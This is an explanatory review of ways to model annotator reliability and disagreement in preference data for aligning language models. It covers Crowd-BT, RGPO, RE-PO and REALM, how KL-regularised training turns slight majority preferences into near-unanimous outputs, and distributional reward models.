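However, several combinations of scores and accuracies can fit the same votes. A 60–40 split could come from perfectly accurate annotators and a score gap of 0.41, from annotators with an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.69, or from annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 and a very large gap. Only the annotators' votes on other pairs can help us choose between these explanations.

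Crowd-BT first fits the item scores as if every annotator were perfectly accurate. It then fits the annotators' accuracies with the scores held fixed, and alternates between the two steps. It also adds an imaginary item that has one win and one loss against every real item, which stops the score of an item that wins all its comparisons from growing without limit.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known reading levels. 624 annotators made 12,728 comparisons, each time choosing the harder of two texts. At its best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the plain model at the same setting. Merging each pair's votes by majority before fitting the scores gave 66.9%. The gain from modelling the annotators' accuracy was small, probably because the annotators were already good, with about half of them rated as perfect by Crowd-BT.

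The gain was larger in a simulation with an average accuracy of 0.67, where the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 80% to 87%. When the average accuracy was only 0.33, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly because it had converged to the reversed ranking. Setting the initial accuracies from five pairs with known answers raised the share to 90%.

The accuracies can also help developers decide whom to ask next. Chen and colleagues choose the pair and annotator expected to give the most information about both the items and the annotator. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labelling cost. When they chose without considering information about annotators, the ranking improved quickly at first but later got worse, because too many pairs went to unreliable people.

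All of these tests had a correct order. Suppose instead that ten annotators compare suggestions of a block-based and a text-based programming language on many prompts, and both are always acceptable. Six annotators always pick blocks and four always pick text. In the first round, Crowd-BT fits a gap of 0.41 to each pair. Each vote for text then has a probability of $0.6 - 0.2\eta$, which is highest when the annotator's accuracy $\eta$ is 0. The four who pick text therefore get an accuracy of 0, and the other six get 1. In the next round, Crowd-BT counts all ten annotators' votes in favor of blocks, including those of the four who always chose text.

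### How RGPO weights contested pairs

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use Dawid and Skene's model to prepare preference data for language models. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable the model makes it than a frozen copy of the original model does:

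$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy and $\beta$ a constant. DPO then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss for the preferred response over the rejected one.

RGPO changes which pairs DPO trains on and how much each one counts:

1. It turns every vote into one of three labels: the first response is better, the two are tied, or the second is better.
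2. It runs Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm, which estimates a three-by-three error table for each annotator and a probability for each label of each pair.
3. It keeps the most probable label. If that label is a tie, it drops the pair.
4. It averages the diagonal of annotator $j$'s error table to get a reliability score $q_j$.
5. For each remaining pair, it ignores the tie votes and computes $P$, the share of the total reliability that belongs to the annotators who picked the first response.
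6. It converts $P$ into an agreement score $s$ and then a weight $\tilde{s}$, and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that weight.

The last step uses entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides are equally strong:

$$s = 1 + P \log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

The scaling coefficient $\lambda$ is 1 by default. If all annotators are equally reliable, the weights are:

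| Vote | Entropy | Agreement $s$ | Weight $\tilde{s}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2–2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A 3–2 vote therefore still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one. Changing $\lambda$ has little effect on this, because $\tilde{s}$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so a unanimous pair can't count more than twice as much as an evenly split one. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the weight of contested pairs as minimal. In their appendix, they also mention normalizing the weights to the range from 0 to 1, but the formula in their comparison of scaling functions doesn't include this step. If normalizing meant stretching the weights to fill that range, it would further reduce the influence of contested pairs.

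### What RGPO gained

Huang and colleagues trained on the helpfulness ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues had studied diverging preferences. MultiPref's ratings come from 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair is rated by two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. About 26% of the individual ratings are ties.

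The researchers added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. SimPO doesn't use the frozen copy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, while IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. The researchers trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts. In both benchmarks, a language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of wins without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval 2 percentages are adjusted for response length.

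| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
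| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, counting the AlpacaEval 2 results without the length adjustment, and worse in four, all with Qwen. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those involved SimPO. The largest gains came from HelpSteer2, where ordinary SimPO had badly damaged both models. RGPO repaired part of the damage, but on Arena-Hard both models still did worse than before any preference training. With DPO and IPO, most of the gains were between one and three points.

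Huang and colleagues ran an ablation with DPO, Llama and MultiPref, removing one part of the method at a time to see where the gains came from.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new labels, and weighting pairs by agreement did little without them. Discounting contested pairs more heavily didn't help either. When Huang and colleagues used the agreement score $s$ directly as the weight, a 3–2 vote counted only 3% as much as a unanimous one, and the AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 35.54, the same as for ordinary DPO. They attribute the drop to the lower weights weakening the overall training signal. Contested pairs may also contain useful information.

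The results varied across values of $\lambda$ by about as much as the gain. The AlpacaEval 2 result was 36.1 with $\lambda$ at 0.5. It rose to 38.3 at 1, fell gradually to 36.4 at 2.5, then jumped to 39.1 at 3. The best result came from the flattest weights, which ranged only from 0.50 to 0.66. The training settings list a single random seed, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

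### Ties that drop out of training

Dawid–Skene aggregation produces many more ties than a simple vote, raising the share of tied pairs from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs, 19% fewer than the 9,177 used for ordinary DPO. Training time per pass through the data also fell by about 19%. The smaller dataset is enough to explain the time saved, though Huang and colleagues attribute it to cleaner supervision.

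Dropping these pairs may also explain much of the improvement in quality. When Huang and colleagues removed only the 4% of ratings that annotators had marked as "not confident" or "random guess", the resulting model scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, achieving about half of RGPO's gain over ordinary DPO. A more informative test would drop as many contested pairs as RGPO does, using a simple rule such as a minimum majority. If that worked as well as RGPO, developers wouldn't need to estimate annotators' reliability.

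On open-ended prompts, an inferred tie may well mean that both responses are acceptable. Leaving out the pair is better than training the model to prefer one response, but it loses the information that both are good. Leaving out ties would also remove pairs of equally bad responses.

RGPO doesn't identify every such pair. One MultiPref prompt asks for good ways to keep food warm, and both responses are lists of suggestions. Two annotators preferred the first list and two the second, yet RGPO labeled the first the winner. With equal reliabilities, the pair would have a weight of 0.50. The first list includes the advice to fill a container with hot water and place the food in it, which would soak the food if followed literally. The votes alone can't show whether the two annotators who chose this list missed that problem or read the advice charitably.

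In a HelpSteer2 example, five annotators compared two continuations of a fantasy story about a battle. Two preferred one version, two preferred the other, and one called it a tie, but RGPO again picked a winner. In both examples, the winner was on the side that won more often across the dataset. Dawid and Skene's model includes how common each label is, and that frequency could have decided an even vote.

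### One true preference per pair

Huang and colleagues assume a "latent true preference" for each comparison, but say they don't intend to force a single objectively correct answer. They describe the true preference as a statistical summary of diverse opinions. That is a reasonable way to interpret the output, but each pair still has exactly one true label in the calculation, and the EM algorithm counts any vote that differs from it as a mistake by the annotator. In a summary for general readers, they acknowledge that people may have different standards. The model can't represent those differences, so someone with an uncommon standard gets a lower reliability score.

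The tie label makes the assumption less rigid, but it can give too little weight to annotators who are good at picking winners and bad at recognizing ties. If an annotator always identifies the better response when there is one but never calls a tie, the diagonal of their table is 1, 0 and 1, which averages 0.67. An annotator who is right 70% of the time on each label scores 0.70. The second annotator therefore gets a slightly higher agreement weight, even on pairs with a clear winner, where the first is never wrong.

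The reliability scores also have a weaker effect than they should. Someone who chooses among the three labels at random has a score of about 0.33. In Dawid and Skene's E-step, that person's votes have no influence, but in RGPO's agreement weight they count half as much as those of an annotator with a score of 0.67. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those who scored below 0.4 had rated very few pairs, so their low scores are weak evidence of how careful they were.

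HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record instead, as if one person had always given the first rating and another had always given the second. The scores therefore don't describe individual people. If many people's ratings appear in the first position, its score is an average over all of them. Scores for the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the positions capture real differences in rating behavior. But the number of ratings per pair varies, so the later positions are filled for only some pairs, and those pairs may be unusual. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using positions in place of annotators may add noise.

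Finally, the benchmarks can't show whether RGPO treats acceptable minority answers fairly. A language model decides which of two responses wins, and it may favor the same answers as the majority. If training made a chatbot always recommend Scratch and never Python, its win rate could stay the same or rise.

### Estimating reliability during training

Unlike RGPO, which estimates reliability before training begins, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it while the language model learns. RE-PO stands for Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, and the method was first called Latent Collective Preference Optimization. It uses the Crowd-BT formula, but takes the probability that one response is better from the language model being trained. Because the model can apply what it learned from other prompts, RE-PO can assess a vote even if nobody else rated that pair.

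Let $p$ be the model's current probability that the response an annotator chose is the better one. In the E-step, the probability that the vote is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

In the M-step, RE-PO trains the model with $w$ as a soft label by minimizing $-[\,w \log p + (1-w)\log(1-p)\,]$. It then updates each annotator's accuracy to the average $w of their votes. In practice, RE-PO processes the data in small batches and moves each accuracy a tenth of the way towards the latest average.

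The table shows the effect of one vote from an annotator with accuracy 0.9. The pull is how strongly the vote increases the score gap in favor of the chosen response. It is $1 - p$ for ordinary DPO and $w - p$ for RE-PO.

| Model's probability $p$ for the chosen response | Probability $w$ that the vote is correct | Pull in ordinary DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
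| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

A vote that the model strongly disagrees with has the most influence in ordinary DPO but little in RE-PO. Cao and colleagues say that training reverses direction for a vote that is probably wrong, but this happens only if the annotator's accuracy is below 0.5. Above 0.5, $w$ is always greater than $p$, so the vote still pulls the model slightly towards the chosen response.

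On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 result from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. RE-PO's 4.4-point gain with Llama is larger than RGPO's 2.8-point gain with the same model and dataset, but the two teams used different training settings. Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO's gains held with a different language model as the judge.

RE-PO's largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from a dataset without annotator identities. RE-PO treated all the preferences as coming from one annotator, so this result doesn't show a benefit from telling annotators apart. The result also depended on the starting accuracy, with 0.9 giving 35.5% and 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 each giving about 31%. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in a few cases.

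Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the annotators' true accuracies if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In their test, which randomly flipped labels in copies of a dataset, the estimates closely followed the real error rates. But both the proof and the test assume there is a true preference that annotators sometimes misreport. If a model leans towards block-based languages, annotators who prefer text-based ones will appear less accurate, so their votes will do less to correct the lean. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look trustworthy.

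### Fine-tuning on individual labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce the answers that annotators gave. Their method is for tasks with a fixed list of $K$ options, such as multiple-choice questions. It assumes that annotator $i$ either follows the model's prediction or guesses:

$$P(\text{label} = y) = b_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1 - b_i}{K}$$

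Here $P_\theta(y)$ is the model's probability for option $y$, and $b_i$ is the annotator's expertise, which the method learns together with the model. Suppose an annotator picks Python from four programming languages, and the model gives Python a probability of 0.2. If the annotator's expertise is 0.9, the two parts of the formula are 0.18 and 0.025, so the vote has 88% of its normal influence on the model. If the expertise is 0.1, the parts are 0.02 and 0.225, and the influence is only 8%.

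Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels from several datasets. For identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, they used labels from the 150 annotators who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM raised the accuracy of a mid-sized model from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority vote. This selection of annotators favored REALM, because an ordinary group would contain many people between the two extremes.

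REALM made almost no difference on GoEmotions, the set of Reddit comments with emotion tags. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to the similar quality of the annotators, whom the dataset's makers had trained. Their explanation fits the comment five annotators tagged in five different ways, although none of them was obviously careless. The test also accepted only one emotion per comment, so a model got no credit for recognizing a second one.

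REALM estimated expertise poorly when there were only two options. On one such task, a simulated annotator who was right 90% of the time got an estimated expertise of only 0.28. This matters for preference data because comparisons also have two options. With two options, REALM's formula is the same as Crowd-BT's, and an expertise of $b$ corresponds to an accuracy of $\eta = (1 + b)/2$, so the annotator's estimated accuracy was 0.64. The low estimate reflects the ambiguity described earlier, in which a model can fit the same votes with lower accuracies and more extreme predictions. Since $b$ can't be negative, REALM never reverses anyone's votes. It would give no weight to the four annotators who always prefer text, instead of counting their votes as evidence against text.

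### What each method treats as the truth

The four methods all weight annotators by how well they match an estimated truth, but that truth takes a different form in each.

| Method | What it treats as the truth | What happens if both answers are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | One score per item, the same for everyone | Scores can be equal, and then neither choice lowers an annotator's accuracy |
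| RGPO | One of three labels per pair | It drops the pair if it infers a tie, and otherwise trains on a winner |
| RE-PO | One error-free preference per pair, with a probability that the model supplies | The probability can stay at 0.5, and then neither choice changes an annotator's accuracy |
| REALM | One correct option per question | It tends to treat votes for the less popular option as guesses |

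Crowd-BT and RE-PO look best suited to items with several acceptable answers, since they can represent two responses as equally good without counting anyone's vote as a mistake, but only if the votes are balanced. When most annotators consistently share a preference, both methods can rate careful annotators who disagree as unreliable.

Comparisons also don't distinguish two useless responses from two excellent ones. Multi-truth inference would, but none of the four methods uses it.

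### Training on the probability of being acceptable

The probabilities from a method such as LTM could serve directly as training targets. This is an inference from the methods described so far, and none of the four papers tests it. Annotators would judge each response separately as acceptable or not. LTM would then estimate the probability $a$ that each response is acceptable, taking each annotator's sensitivity and specificity into account. Finally, developers would train a reward model whose score $f$ predicts that probability:

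$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,a \log \sigma(f) + (1-a)\log(1-\sigma(f))\,\big], \qquad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

RE-PO's loss has the same form, but its soft label describes a preference between two responses. Here, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(f) = a$, which gives a score of $f = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. For the programming prompt, the targets might look like this:

| Suggestion | Probability of being acceptable | Score |
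|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Python | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| JavaScript | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| COBOL | 0.02 | −3.9 |

Scratch and Python both get high scores, and neither has to be ranked below the other. A score of 0 means a response is as likely to be acceptable as not, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model only differences between scores have meaning.

The reliability estimates would change these targets considerably. In the earlier example with three annotators, two answers each had one tick. If developers used the share of ticks as the target, both would get a score of −0.7. With the estimated sensitivities and specificities, the answer that only annotator 1 ticked has a probability of 0.77 and a score of 1.2, while the answer that only annotator 3 ticked has a probability of 0.09 and a score of −2.3.

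Developers who prefer to train on pairs could use the same probabilities. If we treat the two responses as independent, the probability that exactly one of them is acceptable is

$$W = a_A(1-a_B) + a_B(1-a_A)$$

This can serve as the weight of the pair, with $a_A(1-a_B)/W$ as the target probability that A is better. Scratch against COBOL would have a weight of 0.96 and a target of nearly 1. Scratch against Python would have a weight of 0.04 and a target of 0.5, so the pair would hardly affect training. RGPO would give an evenly split pair a weight of 0.50 and train on a winner unless it inferred a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same target for the scores in the table, so the two kinds of training are compatible. But training on the pairs alone would again fail to distinguish two good responses from two bad ones, because both pairs would have low weights.

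With only a few judgments per response, the estimates of $a$ would be rough. Developers could reduce this problem by training the reward model and estimating the annotators' rates together, as RE-PO does, using the reward model's prediction as the prior for each response. But like RE-PO, this method would make annotators look unreliable when they disagree with a biased reward model. Developers would also need a prior or a few known answers to rule out the swapped solution, in which good responses count as bad.

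Disagreements that come from different standards need separate treatment. If 60 of 100 careful annotators accept a response and 40 reject it on principle, LTM can return a probability close to 1, because it models the votes as repeated measurements of a single fact. Developers should then use the share of people who accept the response as the target, or estimate a separate target for each group. A target based on acceptability doesn't measure how good an acceptable response is. If Scratch and Python are both acceptable but nearly everyone finds Scratch slightly better, developers would also need comparisons to teach the model that.

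Neither dataset that Huang and colleagues used is quite right for testing this approach. HelpSteer2 scores each response separately, and researchers could turn those scores into yes-or-no labels by choosing a cutoff, but it doesn't identify the annotators. MultiPref identifies them but records which response they preferred, not whether they found either one acceptable.

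## Where a single reward score fails on open-ended tasks

Suppose again that every annotator accepts both Scratch and Python for the ten-year-old, but 60% pick Scratch when they have to choose. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes scores Scratch ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than Python. That gap describes the votes accurately, but when developers then train a language model to get high scores, the model can end up recommending Scratch almost every time.

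### How 60–40 becomes 98–2

Developers usually balance the score against a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the language model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi} \; E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If there are only two responses, and A has probability $p$ after training and $q$ before it, the objective is

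$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the starting odds are even, the reward gap is ln 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so Scratch gets 98% of the probability. With more than two responses, the formula applies to each pair, so Scratch gets 98% of Scratch and Python's combined probability.

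*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same formula for RLHF and DPO, which raises the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. The table shows Scratch's share after training that starts from even odds.

| Vote | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

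The paper illustrates harmless variation with a choice between two synonyms. A writer with no real preference should use both, but if $\beta$ is 0.01, a 51–49 lean is enough to make one of them almost disappear.

Only a $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the votes, but developers can't simply use that value. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a higher $\beta$ keeps the language model closer to the reference model, which matches human preferences less well. Suppose the reference model gives Scratch and Python 10% each and spreads the other 80% over poor answers that score two points below Python. With a $\beta$ of 1, poor answers would still make up 30% of the output. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, they almost vanish, but Python falls to 2%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the top-scored response,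 however small its lead.

The result also depends on the reference model's initial probabilities. If it favored Python 99 to 1, the same training would raise Scratch to only 37%, although most annotators prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) covers the extreme case, in which the reference model gives a response a probability of 0 or 1 and training can't change it. The paper reports that minority preferences also collapsed in experiments with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

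These formulas describe the end point of training. Developers often stop earlier, so a real chatbot may keep more of its original variety than the table shows.

### Cleaner votes leave the lean in place

Merging the votes first makes the problem worse because the merged label doesn't limit the gap. Even if the reward model's training stopped at a gap of only two points, the language model's odds would be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one.

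Better reliability estimates don't help, because the annotators here are all careful. A perfect estimate gives them equal weights and leaves the vote at 60–40. Even if some of the Scratch votes were careless and removing them brought the vote to 52–48, Scratch would still end up with 69%.

An estimate based on the one-answer assumption can even widen the gap. In the earlier soft-label example, Dawid and Skene's model turned a six-to-four vote into odds of 16 to 1. A reward model trained on those odds would have a gap of ln 16, or 2.8 points, and the language model's odds would be $16^{10}$, about a trillion to one. Lowering the weight of a contested pair, as RGPO does, reduces its influence on training but doesn't change which response the loss favors. RGPO avoids the problem only for the pairs it drops as ties.

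### Pooled votes and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what happens when people who want different things compare many responses and a reward model learns from their comparisons. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied or a passing mood.

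They prove that the Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. At the best fit, the scores satisfy this condition for every response $a$:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

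Borda count can pick a different response from the one with the highest average utility, meaning the one that benefits people most on average. For example, 60% of parents might find Scratch only slightly better than Python, while the other 40% find Scratch nearly useless:

| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 80% |
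| Python | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 70% |
| COBOL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0% |

Scratch beats Python in 60% of comparisons and always beats COBOL, so it gets the highest score. Python would be better on average, but a vote records only which response someone prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few users who need the grant.

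The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. If we replace COBOL with JavaScript, and the 40% prefer JavaScript to Scratch while everyone prefers Python to JavaScript, Scratch wins only 60% of its comparisons and Python still wins 70%. Python now gets the higher score, although the vote between the two hasn't changed and Scratch beats each rival head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count. Here the change happens to favor the answer with broader support.

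Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 40% in the table falsely claimed to prefer COBOL to Scratch, Scratch's share of wins would fall to 60%, and Python would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if the 40% gave Scratch 0.95 instead of 0.2, they would vote the same way, but Scratch would have the higher average. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the average-utility ranking under fairly mild conditions when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Average utility isn't always the better guide, since a small group with extreme preferences can dominate it.

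### Predicting a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts probabilities for a row of evenly spaced scores, which can represent a response that people either love or hate. The spread is meant to reflect differences in what people want, so it shouldn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

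They tested both on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without giving the reward model the criterion used. In the first version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, which indicated that relevant information was missing.

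They then checked how often each reward model ranked a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, which is designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The cautious versions rank each response by the bottom 1% of the scores predicted for it.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
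| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores reduced the harmful choices only when the researchers also used it cautiously, which lowered accuracy by about two points compared with a single score. On creative tasks, this caution could do harm, because ranking by the bottom 1% of the distribution would steer a chatbot towards bland poems. A poem that everyone finds passable, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a cautious score of 0.27, while one that divides readers, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, scores −0.16.

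### How reward models score contested pairs

If reward models gave contested pairs small enough gaps, the later stage would do less damage. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their taxonomy shows what such pairs look like. It has ten causes of disagreement in four classes:

- *Underspecified tasks*, where both responses address a valid reading of the prompt.
- *Style*, which covers length, format, complexity and aesthetic taste. For example, one answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 words and the other had 53.
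- *Refusals*, which cover safety, the system's capabilities, whether to comply at all, and which of two refusals is better.
- *Errors* in a response.

In a sample of response pairs on which annotators disagreed, format contributed to the disagreement in 20% of the pairs from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2. Aesthetic taste contributed in 14% and 22%, respectively. In many of these pairs, a careful annotator could accept both responses.

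Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict the merged HelpSteer2 scores, gave an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The gaps on these pairs were therefore closer to those for clear wins than to those for ties.

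On MultiPref pairs that most annotators considered tied, a Bradley–Terry model trained on merged labels still gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.66. Training on every vote lowered this to 0.58. By the formula above, with even starting odds and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a response with a win probability of 0.66 would get 99.9% of the pair's share, and one with 0.58 would get 96%.

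They also measured how well each reward model could tell contested pairs from agreed ones, using the probability that it ranks a contested pair as more contested than an agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Reward model | MultiPref: matches annotators' choices | MultiPref: detects contested pairs | HelpSteer2: matches annotators' choices | HelpSteer2: detects contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
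| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation, earlier version | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and standard deviation, new version | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five HelpSteer2 scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Both single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on all votes. Keeping every vote gives a better gap on a single item, but this apparently isn't enough when a network has to generalize to new items.

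The earlier version in the table follows Siththaranjan and colleagues and was much worse at predicting preferences. The new version also learns from ties and from how strong each preference was. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose two responses have equal mean scores and their scores vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 76% ties and hardly any significant preferences. If each has a standard deviation of 1, it predicts 28% ties, and 14% of annotators significantly preferring each response. A single score can't distinguish these two cases, although each response may suit everyone in the first and only half the people in the second.

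The gain is modest, and 0.615 and 0.648 are still far from perfect detection. Training requires several ratings per pair, but the trained model can flag new pairs without any. Developers could then remove the flagged pairs or handle them separately.

LLM judges had a similar problem. One picked a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, compared with 73% of agreed pairs and 43% of ties. Evaluation can therefore favor the same narrow set of answers as training.

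### Many ratings of the same open-ended answer

With three to five ratings per pair, it is hard to tell whether two responses are equally good. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues therefore collected 25 ratings per item. They used GPT-4o to select 26,070 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. About 58% ask for creative content and 15% for ideas. They had 2,296 people rate responses to 50 of the prompts. They then compared the average human rating with the scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each response.

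The researchers expected the scores to match human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality. The table shows the average correlations for all 750 responses and for the 40% with the most similar human ratings, selected in several ways.

| Scores | All responses | Similar quality, selected from all prompts together | Similar quality, selected within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
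| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Language models' probabilities | 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

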